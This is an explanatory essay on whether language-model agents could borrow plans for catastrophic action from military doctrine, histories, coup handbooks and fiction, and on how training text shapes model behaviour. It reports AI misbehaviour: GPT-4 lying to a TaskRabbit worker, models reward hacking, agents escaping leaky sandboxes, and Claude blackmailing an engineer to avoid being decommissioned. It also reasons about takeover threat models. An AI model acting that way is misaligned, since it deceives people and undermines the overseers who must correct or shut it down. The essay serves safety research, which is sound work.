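# Can language-model agents borrow their plans from human strategy writing?

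## What is the argument that a language model can borrow its plans?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Developers now connect these models to web browsers, command lines and other software, so the text can trigger actions. Researchers disagree about how much harm this could do. Some sceptics hold that a language model could not cause a catastrophe on purpose, because it cannot predict the results of its actions and therefore cannot plan. One reply is that a model could borrow a plan it was unable to devise. Generals, politicians, spies and novelists have spent centuries working out how to gain power and deceive opponents. They wrote much of it down, and developers have trained the models on those writings.

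### How a language model learns, and how it becomes an agent

Developers train a language model on a corpus, a very large body of text. They give the model the start of a passage, and it assigns a probability to every word that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the word that actually followed. This works for text because a language has a finite number of words, as LeCun and Manyika explain in *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation between the computer scientist Yann LeCun and the Google executive James Manyika. The Decoder, a technology news site, puts the corpus of a large model at roughly 30 trillion words, which would take a person half a million years to read. Such a corpus includes military histories and spy novels as well as recipes and court records.

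In a second round of training, people rate the model's answers, and the training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. When the output is a program or a mathematical proof, a computer can check it, so people don't have to rate it.

To turn the model into an agent, developers give it a goal in ordinary language and run it in a loop. The model writes a next step, such as a command to open a file. Other software runs the command and adds the result to the model's input, which the model uses to write another step. *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, an essay by two philosophers who think this design makes AI safer, describes such agents as systems that make plans and update them as they go.

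### Planning a trip to Paris

LeCun often illustrates planning with a trip from his office at New York University to Paris, as he did in March 2024 in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. We can use the same example to define the terms of the debate.

A *plan* is a sequence of steps meant to reach a goal. A plan for a trip, for example, might be to get to the airport and then catch a plane. Each step breaks down into smaller ones. Getting to the airport means hailing a taxi, which means going down to the street, which means standing up from the chair.

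A *world model* is anything that predicts the next state of the surroundings from the present state and an action. The traveller already has one, and can use it to predict, for example, that a taxi at five o'clock will reach the airport by half past six. In symbols, if s(t) is the state at time t and a(t) is the action, the world model is a function f with s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t)).

*Simulation* means using the world model to try out actions before taking any of them. The traveller imagines taking the taxi, then the train, and compares where each leads. Each imagined sequence is a *rollout*. Formally, the planner searches for the actions a(0), a(1), …, a(T−1) whose predicted final state s(T) is closest to the goal. Engineers call this model predictive control, and LeCun points out that they have computed rocket trajectories this way since the early 1960s.

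The traveller could also skip all of that and ask a colleague who flies to Paris every month. The colleague's advice, "Leave three hours ahead and take a taxi", is a *borrowed plan*. If the taxi drivers are on strike, the traveller has to take the train instead and leave earlier, which is *adaptation*. Finding the right platform and reaching the gate before it closes is *execution*, and the traveller can fail at this and miss the flight even if the colleague's advice was perfect.

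### The sceptic's argument

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. To cause a catastrophe deliberately, an agent needs a plan for a situation with no precedent.
2. Making a plan for such a situation requires simulation.
3. Language models cannot simulate.
4. So language models are not dangerous in this way.

LeCun is the best-known person to hold a view like this. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on neural networks, and he now chairs AMI Labs, a company that builds world models. His recent statements include most parts of the argument, though he doesn't set them out as a list.

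LeCun is bluntest about step 3. In Gamble's *AI for the Real World*, an interview by an investor in LeCun's company, he calls language models "completely incapable" of predicting the consequences of their actions. Fortune (2026) reported that he stated step 2 at Davos in January 2026, saying that people can predict the consequences of what they do, and "that's what allows us to plan". In the conversation with Manyika, he said that a world model lets a person plan in a situation they have never faced, whereas with a language model "you must train the system for all situations it may encounter". According to The Decoder, he drew the conclusion in a late 2025 debate with Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, arguing that language models pose no existential threat at present because they cannot truly plan.

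Step 1 mostly goes unstated, but the argument fails without it. If an agent could do catastrophic harm by repeating something from its training data, its inability to handle new situations would not protect anyone. The step is plausible for a machine takeover, since none has ever happened, but much less so for a cyberattack or a large fraud.

LeCun's position is also narrower than the four steps suggest. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) records him telling an audience that acting without predicting the consequences "might be dangerous". So he does not think such agents are harmless, though presumably he worries that they will blunder, not that they will scheme. His claim about planning covers only what he calls a pure language model. He grants that some systems do a very primitive kind of search by generating many candidate answers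 and using a separate network to pick the best.

He makes an exception for coding and mathematics, where, he told Gamble, reasoning is more or less the manipulation of symbols. He treats these as narrow cases, but the exception looks large when the question is about dangerous agents. His examples of what current AI cannot do are mostly physical, like clearing a dinner table or getting up from a chair, whereas an agent at a command line works in code.

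His most recent comments rest on different grounds. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents had done exactly what people asked of them, and that the sandboxes, the sealed-off environments meant to contain them, were leaky. That may well be right, but it is a point about oversight and would hold even if the agents were excellent planners.

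### The reply and its four conditions

The reply is that step 2, the claim that planning for a new situation requires simulation, is false. A situation can be new as a whole even if its parts are familiar. No machine has ever taken power from people, but people have bribed officials, forged papers and talked their way past guards many times, and some of them recorded how it went. Where these records are honest, they contain the real outcome, whereas a simulation only predicts one. An agent that assembled its plan from such pieces would rely on other people's foresight and trial and error.

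Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, gave an early statement of the idea in October 2023. In the CBS News interview *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise* (2023), Scott Pelley asked why people could not simply turn off a malevolent system. Hinton answered that such systems would know how to manipulate people, having learned from "all the novels that were ever written" and from the books of Machiavelli, who wrote about how rulers win and keep power.

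A reader can know what Machiavelli advised without knowing how to use it on a wary engineer who can switch the system off. Hinton later offered a mechanism, which Schwartz quotes in *AI pioneer warns that machines are better at emotional manipulation*. Documents on the web contain a lot of manipulation, and a system that learns to predict the next word in them "has learned by example how to do it". This version of the argument is better because it relies less on advice about manipulation, which may be bad advice, and more on the many examples of people manipulating others. But it is still a claim about persuasion, and a long plan needs more than that.

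Surprisingly, the most careful support for the reply comes from LeCun. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Fridman pressed him on whether a language model could write out the steps from New York to Paris. LeCun agreed that it could, as far as words can describe the steps, provided it had trained on plans of that kind. He added that people mostly borrow too, since most of the high-level plans they use are ones they have seen or heard from others, and that a person who had never heard of airplanes would probably not be able to work out the trip. He disagrees with the reply about what happens beyond the examples, where he thinks a model can only "regurgitate the template".

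For the reply to succeed, four things have to be true:

1. The texts contain usable plans.
2. The model has absorbed those plans in training.
3. The model can adapt them to a case they were not written for.
4. The agent can execute the result.

If all four hold, an agent can act on a workable plan in a new situation without simulating anything, and step 2 of the sceptic's argument is false.

The condition that is easiest to take for granted is that the plans are usable. *Could simulating an AGI taking over the world actually lead*, an online discussion of whether a model might cause an AI takeover by telling a story about one, concedes that most stories are not meant as realistic plans. A plan in a novel can work because the author makes a guard look away at the right moment, which a real planner can't count on.

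A well-known test of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, bears on absorption. The model told a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, that it was visually impaired, so that the worker would solve a captcha for it (the puzzle a website uses to keep programs out). According to Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026), OpenAI's researchers had told the model to use TaskRabbit and given it an account and a false identity. The essay explains the lie as likely text, because the internet is full of accounts of how hard captchas are for people with poor sight, and concludes that there was no diabolical plan. That seems fair, but it does not weaken the borrowed-plan reply, which says that a model can use a fitting excuse without inventing it because people have already written it down many times.

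The same episode counts against the reply on execution, because the model lost track of what it was doing halfway through the job and the researchers had to nudge it. GPT-4 is old enough that this is weak evidence about present agents, but the distinction between having a plan and carrying it out still applies. The online discussion about takeover stories also points out that a model might tell an excellent and realistic story about seizing power but be unable to act it out, for instance because it is badly calibrated, meaning that its confidence does not match how often it is right. The discussion adds that a sufficiently capable model could correct for this while running. Knowing about a danger may also not be enough to avoid it. Mazarr (2026), in *AI as Strategist*, had Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini respond to one another's moves in strategy scenarios, and found that models aware of the risk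 of escalation could still be drawn into it. He calls this evidence anecdotal.

The reply is probably weakest on adaptation. Swapping the taxi for the train requires judging whether the train will arrive in time, and that looks very much like a prediction. If every useful change to an old plan takes a small simulation, then step 2 is right and borrowing only makes the simulations shorter. A defender can answer that the corpus also contains many examples of people changing their plans, so a model could learn typical substitutions the same way it learned the plans. That is surely enough for taxis and trains, but it is much less clear that it is enough when the usual substitute would fail for a reason nobody has written about.

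Both sides are arguing about what agents are able to do. Even if the reply is entirely correct, it doesn't show that any agent would pursue a catastrophic goal, or that its developers would fail to catch it in time.

If one of the four conditions turned out to be false, the reply would fail and step 2 would stand again, but the sceptic would still need step 3, the claim that language models cannot simulate. That claim may itself be wrong. Brown pointed out in the debate with LeCun that models solve Mathematical Olympiad problems that were not in their training data. An agent that can simulate would not need to borrow plans, though it might well borrow one to save effort and then check it.

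## What do strategy texts record, and what do they leave out?

The borrowed-plan reply depends first on whether strategy writing contains plans worth borrowing. A complete plan has an aim, an order of steps, the conditions under which the steps work, the moves an opponent is likely to make in response, and some evidence of how things turned out when people tried it. The colleague's advice about flying to Paris had an aim and two steps, but left out the condition that the taxi drivers are working. Strategy writing has many such gaps, but they differ from one kind of text to another, so a model trained on every kind could perhaps fill a gap in one text with material from another.

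### Doctrine

Doctrine is the official body of principles and procedures by which an armed force plans and fights. The US Department of Defense's dictionary, quoted in Navy Warfare Development Command's *Doctrine* (2001), defines it as the fundamental principles by which forces guide their actions in support of national objectives, and cautions that it is "authoritative but requires judgment in application". More recent wording is softer. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Publications*, doctrine has been "official advice" since January 2019, and the commander's judgment is "paramount in all situations".

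Doctrine manuals are strongest on the order of steps. In American planning manuals, for example, a staff analyses its mission, draws up several courses of action (candidate plans for the commander to choose between), and then wargames each one by playing it through against the enemy's likely responses. An agent could follow this procedure exactly and would still have to predict how each plan would play out, because a wargame is a simulation.

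Strategy texts leave out the aim, which political leaders and senior officers set. They also leave out most of the evidence. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe doctrine as "distilled insights and wisdom" from past operations. Distilling leaves readers with the rules but not the battles behind them, including any in which the rules failed.

Some rules also exist mainly to coordinate a force rather than to defeat an enemy. In 1915 Dudley Knox, an American naval officer, wrote that doctrine lets subordinate commanders act promptly and in harmony without referring each decision to a superior. A decent rule that every officer knows serves that purpose better than an excellent one that only half of them have learned.

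### What Clausewitz and Moltke thought a book could do

In *On War*, Clausewitz, a Prussian general who had fought against Napoleon, gave the classic account of how far writing can guide a commander. He criticized earlier writers who tried to turn war into a set of rules. One school treated superior numbers at the decisive point as the whole secret of war. Another author reduced an army's situation to the angle between the army and its base.

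Clausewitz objected that these writers looked for fixed quantities where everything is uncertain, and that they counted troops and supplies but ignored courage and fear. He also objected that they described only one side, although in war the enemy reacts. This reaction is especially hard to write down because a theory deals with classes of cases, and the enemy's answer to a particular move is always an individual case. He concluded that no theory could support a commander in every situation.

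Clausewitz wanted theory to be a form of study. A writer can analyse what each means of war tends to achieve and check the analysis against military history, and a reader who works through it will judge better. Clausewitz wrote that theory should "educate the mind of the future leader in War" but not accompany him to the battlefield, just as a good tutor does not lead a pupil by the hand for life. In a reader's guide on the website Clausewitz Studies, Michael Handel concludes that students should not expect books like *On War* to give specific guidance for action.

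This counts against borrowing rules. It counts less clearly against borrowing in general, because Clausewitz also thought that thorough familiarity with past cases turns knowledge into something closer to skill. A defender of the reply could say that training on thousands of military histories does the same for a model, though that depends on what a model learns from a text in training.

He also thought theory was easier to write for tactics than for strategy, and easier where results are physical. A junior officer has few ends and means to consider and can see most of the relevant facts, whereas a commander-in-chief must rely almost entirely on talent. He noted that people first conducted war systematically in sieges. Breaking into a computer looks more like a siege than a campaign, so a written plan for it should be more useful than a written plan for taking over a country.

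Clausewitz used the word *friction* for everything that makes real war harder than war on paper. He gives the example of a traveller who expects to cover the last two stages of the day's journey easily, but finds no fresh horses at the post station, then bad roads and a dark night, and is glad to reach any lodging at all. Such troubles are too ordinary for anyone to write into a plan, and in an army thousands of people run into them at once.

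Helmuth von Moltke, who directed the Prussian general staff in the wars of 1866 and 1870–71, was more specific about how far ahead a plan can reach. In an 1871 essay, excerpted in English on the quotation site WIST, he wrote that no plan "extends with any certainty beyond the first contact" with the enemy's main force. Victory or defeat in the first battle changes the situation so much that the commander has to make new decisions. Moltke still thought planning was worthwhile, and he planned his armies' movements up to the first battle in great detail. The usual paraphrase of his remark, that no plan survives contact with the enemy, makes planning sound pointless.

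Even the milder original implies that a plan borrowed from a text can guide an agent only until an opponent responds. After that, the agent faces a situation the text does not describe. The response comes later if the opponent hasn't noticed anything.

### Histories, and the case of Cannae

Histories record particular cases with known outcomes, which doctrine lacks. Clausewitz listed four uses for historical examples: explaining an idea, showing how it applies, proving that something is possible, and deriving a doctrine. One good case is enough to prove that something is possible, but deriving a doctrine takes far more evidence because the writer has to know why something worked, and historians often can't tell how much of it was luck. It also isn't obvious which case applies to a new situation. Engelsberg Ideas' *Will machines make strategy?* recounts that during the Cuban missile crisis,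 Robert Kennedy cited Pearl Harbor to argue against a surprise attack, while General Curtis LeMay cited Munich to argue for one.

Probably the most famous attempt to take a war plan from a history book was made by Alfred von Schlieffen, the chief of the German general staff. In 1900 he was impressed by a new reconstruction of the battle of Cannae, published that year by the Berlin historian Hans Delbrück. At Cannae, in southern Italy, the Carthaginian general Hannibal surrounded and destroyed a larger Roman army in 216 BC. His centre gave ground and drew the Romans in, the infantry on his wings turned inwards, and his cavalry closed the rear. Schlieffen later wrote a series of essays called *Cannae*, in which he argued that a modern army could still destroy its enemy as Hannibal had, by attacking the flanks and rear. Schlieffen had served as an officer in two wars, but he never directed one,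 as Ehlert, Epkenhans and Gross point out in *The Historiography of Schlieffen and the Schlieffen Plan*, and he had to get much of his experience of command from books.

In *The Schlieffen Plan*, a memorandum on war against France, Schlieffen (1905) proposed sending a very strong right wing through Belgium and the Netherlands, past the French fortresses and into the rear of the French army. The plan kept Hannibal's general idea of avoiding the front, getting behind the enemy and destroying the whole army at once.

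Schlieffen's plan differed from Hannibal's battle in many other ways. Hannibal fought for a day on one field, while Schlieffen's right wing would have to march for weeks against a French army that could move troops by rail. Hannibal enveloped the Romans from both sides, but Schlieffen's memorandum put nearly all the force on one side. The Romans also helped Hannibal by pushing forward into his centre, and Schlieffen could not count on the French to do the same.

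Hannibal won the battle, but Rome raised new armies and eventually won the war, which should have worried anyone who copied his plan. In 1914 the German armies advanced through Belgium and then had to retreat. The two sides dug trenches from the North Sea to the Swiss frontier and fought a long war of attrition. A pattern for winning a battle also leaves out the reason for fighting it. *War Without Policy*, a thesis on the German army between 1866 and 1914, makes the related criticism that the army rejected Clausewitz's view that policy comes first, which made its way of war a weaker tool of policy.

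The 1914 campaign may not have tested Schlieffen's plan, however. His successor, the elder Moltke's nephew and namesake, weakened the right wing to send more troops east. After the war some officers blamed the defeat on these changes. In *Helmuth von Moltke and the Origins of the First World War*, Mombauer holds General Wilhelm Groener chiefly responsible for the resulting "Schlieffen myth", because his many publications idealised Schlieffen and lamented every change to the plan.

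In *The Schlieffen Plan Debate 1999-2011*, Zuber contends that Schlieffen's memorandum was never the German war plan, although several senior historians had said it was. Zuber counts seventeen journal articles in the debate, about half of them his own.

It is also unclear how much Cannae influenced Schlieffen. His essays on the battle began to appear in 1909, after he had retired, so he may have used Hannibal to justify an idea he already held. If so, this case is weaker evidence about borrowing than it first appears. The essays still became standard reading at military academies in Europe and the United States after the First World War.

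### Handbooks for coups and break-ins

*Coup d'État* (Luttwak, 2016), a handbook first published in 1968, comes closer to a complete plan than doctrine does. Its aim is to seize power, and it sets out the conditions for a coup, which Kirkus Reviews summarised in 1969 as a backward economy, politics confined to a few people, a centralised government and little control from abroad. It also covers recruitment, the timing of the seizure and how forces loyal to the government might intervene. The revised edition adds a list of coups and attempts from 1945 to 2010, with figures on how many succeeded.

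The texts contain all five parts of a plan, but they were written for a particular kind of reader. In *A Season of Coups*, an account of plots in the Philippines in 1986 and 1987, Nemenzo stresses that coups are carried out by insiders who already hold positions of power. A program has no military rank and no former classmates commanding tank battalions. Even a well-placed plotter needs people to obey. Luttwak said in an interview with Baskin that people would ignore anyone who seized the White House and began telephoning orders, unless voters had recognisably elected that person.

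Nemenzo also describes a standard step that failed because it lacked a condition hardly anyone would think to write down. In January 1987, soldiers under Colonel Oscar Canlas took over a television station in Manila in the early hours, when it was off the air. The technicians had gone home and Canlas had brought none of his own, which defeated the purpose of capturing the station. A language model might do better here, because its training corpus includes plenty of writing about how television stations work, which can fill in what a strategy text leaves out.

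There is little evidence that plotters have used Luttwak's book, and most of it comes from Luttwak. His best example is Mohammad Oufkir, Morocco's defence minister. In August 1972 fighter jets, reportedly on Oufkir's orders, fired on King Hassan II's airliner but failed to bring it down. Oufkir died of gunshot wounds the same day, and Luttwak writes that a search of his study found a heavily annotated copy of the French edition. That would show that Oufkir read the book carefully, but not that he used it to plan the attack, which was very different from the swift and bloodless seizure that Luttwak describes.

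Luttwak also states that the book's use in two successive coups in the Philippines is documented, but he doesn't name the coups. He told Baskin instead that one of the Philippine coup-makers said they had used it to prevent further coups. His accounts of his purpose also conflict. He told Baskin that he had set out to explain "how to do it", but in the 2016 preface he denies that he meant to supply a do-it-yourself manual.

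The book may have helped governments more than plotters, although this too rests on Luttwak's word. Security officials in more than one country told him that it had influenced their precautions. The main precaution is to keep several armed forces, so that none has a monopoly of force. He contrasts this with South Korea, which merged three security organisations into one. Two years later the general in charge, Chun Doo Hwan, used the merged organisation to seize power.

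A published plan can go out of date, because the people it threatens can read it too and because the world changes in other ways. An agent that followed the 1968 edition of Luttwak's *Coup d'État* would capture the national radio station, but Luttwak now thinks a plotter would gain little by that.

Writing on computer security records counter-moves more systematically. ATT&CK, a public catalogue maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, lists techniques that intruders have used in real attacks. A typical entry describes the technique, names groups that have used it and suggests ways to detect or block it. The catalogue sorts techniques by purpose, such as getting into a network or stealing data. Readers have to work out for themselves which techniques would succeed against a given network, and in what order to try them.

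### Fiction

Soldiers have long used stories to think about future wars. In 1871 George Chesney, a British army officer, published *The Battle of Dorking*, a story about a successful invasion of England, to argue that the army needed reform. *Ghost Fleet* (2015), a novel by P. W. Singer and August Cole about a war between the United States and China, has hundreds of endnotes on real technology. A few years later the French defence ministry recruited science-fiction writers to imagine threats that its own planners might miss. Such projects are meant to widen the range of possibilities officers consider.

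A story's costs, timings and odds can be wrong as long as the reader doesn't notice, even though it can look like the most complete kind of plan, with an aim, a series of steps, an opponent who fights back and an ending. A real invader's main problem would have been getting past the Royal Navy, then the strongest in the world. In his story, Chesney gets around this by having mysterious "engines" sink the ships.

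Thriller writers also tend to withhold the plans that work from the reader beforehand. When the characters explain a plan in full in advance, it usually goes wrong, because if it went as described, the reader would go through the same events twice.

Readers can't always tell which parts of a text are invented. A reviewer in Small Wars Journal complained that another coup handbook, co-written by David Hebditch, mixes historical episodes with a made-up plot against the British government without making clear where the fiction stops. If a careful human reader can't find the boundary, a model trained on the book may not find it either. This problem is separate from any influence that stories about AI have on a model's behavior.

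### How the record is skewed

People with a working secret plan have good reason not to publish it. Writers therefore depend on whoever will talk, and those people have often lost. Luttwak's contacts in Beirut, for instance, included an ousted chief of Syrian military intelligence.

Secrecy also affects which cases are recorded. Military history gives a lot of space to plans that worked, because armies celebrate and study their victories. Records of crime and conspiracy favour plans that failed, because failed plots lead to trials, while undetected frauds go unrecorded. An agent that learns from these texts inherits both distortions. It could correct for them where it can practise easily, for example by trying an attack many times on a copy of some software, but nobody can rehearse a coup that way.

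Hindsight is harder to remove. Groener knew how the war had ended when he explained what had gone wrong in 1914, and a reader who had only his version would conclude that Germany would have won with a stronger right wing. A model has probably trained on objections to his account too. But a popular story is repeated far more often than its correction, and because a language model learns which words are likely, it may well learn the story better.

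Strategy texts also reflect human limits that would not bind an agent. Clausewitz thought that danger and responsibility weigh on every commander's judgment, and human plans have to allow for fear, hunger and sleep. An agent could leave out those allowances for itself, but not for any people it had to recruit or deceive.

The biggest difference between people and language-model agents is probably in coordination. People keep plans simple because many of them have to remember the same plan and act on it together. Coordination is also risky. Luttwak explains that a coup requires agreements, which require conversations that a government spy can overhear. Failing to coordinate can also expose a plot. In the Philippines in February 1986, according to Nemenzo, officers connected with a planned coup publicly protested election fraud without coordinating with one another. This alerted the armed forces'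 chief of staff, and the plotters had to settle for a hurried mutiny.

Copies of a single model can start with the same knowledge and instructions, so they would have less need to recruit and brief one another. In principle, they could pursue hundreds of small plans at once and drop the ones that stalled, which no general staff could manage. It is unclear whether real agents could keep such an effort on track. The written record would not help them much, because people had little reason to write down plans too complicated for any group of people to follow.

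## How does text in the training data turn into what a model does?

Most texts that an agent could borrow a plan from reach it through training. Training on a book adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights. The model usually has no copy of the book to consult, only the book's effect on those weights.

Training on a text can teach a model facts, procedures and dispositions, which are tendencies to act in a certain way. A swindler's memoir, for example, contains facts, such as which papers a bank clerk asked to see in 1970. It also describes procedures that carry over to other clerks and other banks. And it may affect the model's dispositions, by making it more likely to write a lie when the truth would be awkward. The borrowed-plan reply depends mostly on procedures, but much of the experimental evidence is about dispositions.

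### Facts and procedures

If LeCun is right that a model can only "regurgitate the template", a model that solves a problem must have stored the answer, or something very close to it, during training. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, checked this for simple mathematics by estimating which training documents had affected particular answers.

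The obvious way to find out whether a document mattered is to delete it, train the model again from scratch and see whether the answer changes. Nobody can afford to do that for millions of documents, so Ruis and colleagues used *influence functions*, which estimate the result without retraining. They imagine giving one document slightly more weight in training, and work out how the finished model would shift and what the shift would do to the answer. In symbols, the influence of a document x on an answer is

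I(x) = −∇g(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, L(x, θ) is its prediction error on the document, and g(θ) is the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the answer. From right to left in the formula, the gradient ∇L gives the direction in which the document pulls the weights. The matrix H measures how firmly the rest of the corpus holds them in place, so multiplying by its inverse gives the resulting shift. The gradient ∇g then shows whether that shift makes the answer more or less likely. For a model with billions of weights, H is too large to compute, so the researchers approximated it.

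They applied the method to two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, and to 5 million documents sampled from the models' training data. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions were school mathematics, such as working out (7 − 4) × 7 or finding the slope of the line through two points.

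For the factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one, which had more obscure questions. For the reasoning questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. The corpus contained many of the intermediate results, but in documents that ranked low. The documents that ranked high tended to show the method. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's top 100 included a document that explained how to calculate a slope, as a formula or in code. A document that influenced the model's answer to one slope question also tended to influence its answers to the others, which makes sense if the model had learned a method from it that works for any pair of points.

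This is good evidence that a model can take a procedure from human writing and apply it to a case that nobody wrote about. But the cases are very easy, because the model only has to swap one pair of numbers for another and has no opponent. Documents that helped with one kind of problem, such as finding slopes, also mostly did not help with others, such as arithmetic. The researchers could examine only a sample of the corpus, so they may have missed the most influential documents, although they give reasons to doubt that.

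There is some evidence that part of what a model learns about procedures doesn't depend on subject matter. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that models learned language, code and mathematics better when they first trained on abstract, structured data with no real-world content. This finding doesn't establish whether anything similar holds for planning against an opponent.

### Dispositions

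Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran an early experiment on whether a model adopts behavior that its training text only describes. The behavior was *reward hacking*, getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring without doing what was asked. For example, a model asked to write a program might overwrite the test that checks the program.

In early 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues published *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. They had a model write two large sets of documents, one in which Claude often hacks its rewards and one in which it never does. Both sets discuss reward hacking in general terms, with no examples of anyone doing it. The researchers trained several models on one set or the other and then tested them on office-style tasks that gave an incentive to cheat. In the largest model, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to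 9.1% after the first set and fell to 3.5% after the second. In a version of Claude Haiku, a smaller model, it rose from 4.1% to 7.2% after the first set and fell to 2.9% after the second. One of the other models did not hack its rewards more often after the first set, and the researchers could not explain why.

The programming tasks separate a model's inclination to do something from its knowledge of how to do it unusually well. The documents did not show how to overwrite a test, but the Haiku model trained on the first set tried it in 0.09% of cases, against 0.02% for the ordinary model, and was the only one that ever succeeded. It must have got the technique partly from general training in programming and partly from the task itself, which included the flawed scoring code with comments pointing out the flaw. So training on a text can make a model more likely to do something that the text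 does not explain how to do.

These rates are very low, and the researchers call the work preliminary. When they added more realistic training in helpful behaviour, the increase in test overwriting disappeared, but some milder effects remained.

Hu and colleagues started from models already trained on most of the internet. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch so they could vary the text about AI in the training data. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One trained on ordinary web text. Another trained on text with most discussion of AI filtered out, including discussion of fictional machines like HAL 9000. Two more trained on ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, in which an AI facing a high-stakes choice behaves badly for one model and well for the other.

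The test had 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or secretly to its own. The researchers wrote the artificial documents to match most of the scenarios, but left some scenarios without matching documents to see whether any effect would spread to them. The table gives the share of bad choices.

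| What the model read | Scenarios matched by the documents | Held-back scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The good examples clearly worked. The evidence for the bad ones is less convincing, since a model that guessed would score 50%, and they made no difference to the held-back scenarios. They had a much larger effect when the researchers saved them for the last 1% of training, after which the model chose badly in 74% of the matched scenarios and 68% of the others. This suggests that a small amount of text late in training can matter more than a larger amount spread throughout, so old science fiction scattered through a corpus may be less of a concern.

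All the models then went through the same further training in safe and helpful behaviour. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose badly 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples. The model trained on bad examples throughout chose badly 21% of the time, less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. If so, removing every bad example from the training data could backfire. They also note that their test measures "propensities rather than execution", since the models only had to pick A or B.

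### Acting a part

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) offers an explanation of why a description of an AI can change how a model behaves. A model continues text in a way that fits its training data. To turn it into a chatbot, developers put a description of a helpful assistant and some sample dialogue before the user's message. The most likely continuation is whatever that assistant would say next, so the model in effect plays the part.

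The training data contains many other characters, from novels, screenplays and biographies, and a model can drift into playing one of them as a conversation goes on. It may answer like a jilted lover if the user writes like someone in a love story, or like a machine in a science-fiction film if the user threatens to switch it off. Shanahan and colleagues argue that this can be dangerous even if the model is only playing a role, since a chatbot with access to email or a bank account can send real money while playing a crook. They warn that "life will imitate art, quite literally", because the machine that turns on people to save itself is such a familiar character.

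Shanahan and colleagues also compare a model to a player of twenty questions who never chooses an object and just gives answers that are consistent with the earlier ones. If the user asks for the final answer again, the model may name a different object. This suggests that a model playing a schemer could hint at a secret plan without having one. Shanahan and colleagues note that a model could commit to a choice by writing it down where the user can't see it. Current agents often write plans down and read them back, so they can stick to one.

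The account is about base models, which have had only the first round of training, and Shanahan and colleagues say it is unclear how well it fits models trained further. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think something like it still explained a failure in the Claude 4 models, which had plenty of later training. In one test, Claude handled a company's email and discovered that it was about to be decommissioned and that Kyle, the man in charge of this, was having an affair. Claude sometimes responded by trying to blackmail him.

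Kutasov and colleagues attribute this behavior to later training that covered conversations but hardly any tool use. In their account, the model treated an unfamiliar prompt as the opening of a drama and behaved as AIs in dramas do. A similar test fits this explanation, since Claude behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had some other name. Kutasov and colleagues think the model most likely learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction, but they did not test this by removing science fiction from the training data. Tice and colleagues' filter comes closest to that test, though on much smaller models.

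Their attempts to fix the problem also bear on how dispositions form:

- Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations cut the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%, averaged over three tests.
- When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.
- Conversations in which a user has the dilemma and the assistant gives advice worked even better for their size. Three million tokens of these did as well as 85 million tokens of temptation scenarios with reasons.
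- In a separate experiment, the researchers used documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should act and why, together with stories about AIs behaving well. Blackmail fell from 65% to 19%.

The stories were not about blackmail, so the models had carried a disposition from fiction into a new situation. Tice and colleagues had much less success with stories. Among other things, they rewrote old novels such as *Huckleberry Finn* to include a loyal AI companion, but this worked far worse than documents about high-stakes choices. Their models may have been too small to generalize from the stories, or the novels may have contained too much plot and too little about the AI. Kutasov and colleagues also included the AI's reasons for its actions in their stories, but they are unsure which feature of the stories matters.

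The blackmail itself took hardly any planning, because the researchers had put the secret, the victim and the means of reaching him in the same inbox. The model only had to recognise a very familiar plot. The test counts any blackmail threat the model makes, even one that Kyle would have forwarded to the police and that would not have saved the model.

### Taking the text away

Influence functions estimate how a model would differ if a document were left out of its training data. For a whole topic, researchers can test this directly by training a model without the text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion weights with and without text on an area of biology with both legitimate and harmful uses. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8 or 9% of the corpus.

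The filtered models did no better than chance at judging answers to questions on the topic when each answer was shown separately. They scored as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 further steps of training on 300 million tokens about the topic, but the models' knowledge of it stayed low. So the missing text had been the source of the knowledge, which could not easily be inferred from the remaining text.

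But the filtered models could still use the text when it was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues made a second test of 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers, and the models did well when given the relevant summary. The researchers conclude that filtering cannot protect against a model that can search for the information. They add that such a model would be of limited help to a person, because the person could run the same search. That seems right for human misuse, but for an agent acting on its own, what matters is whether it can find and use the text itself.

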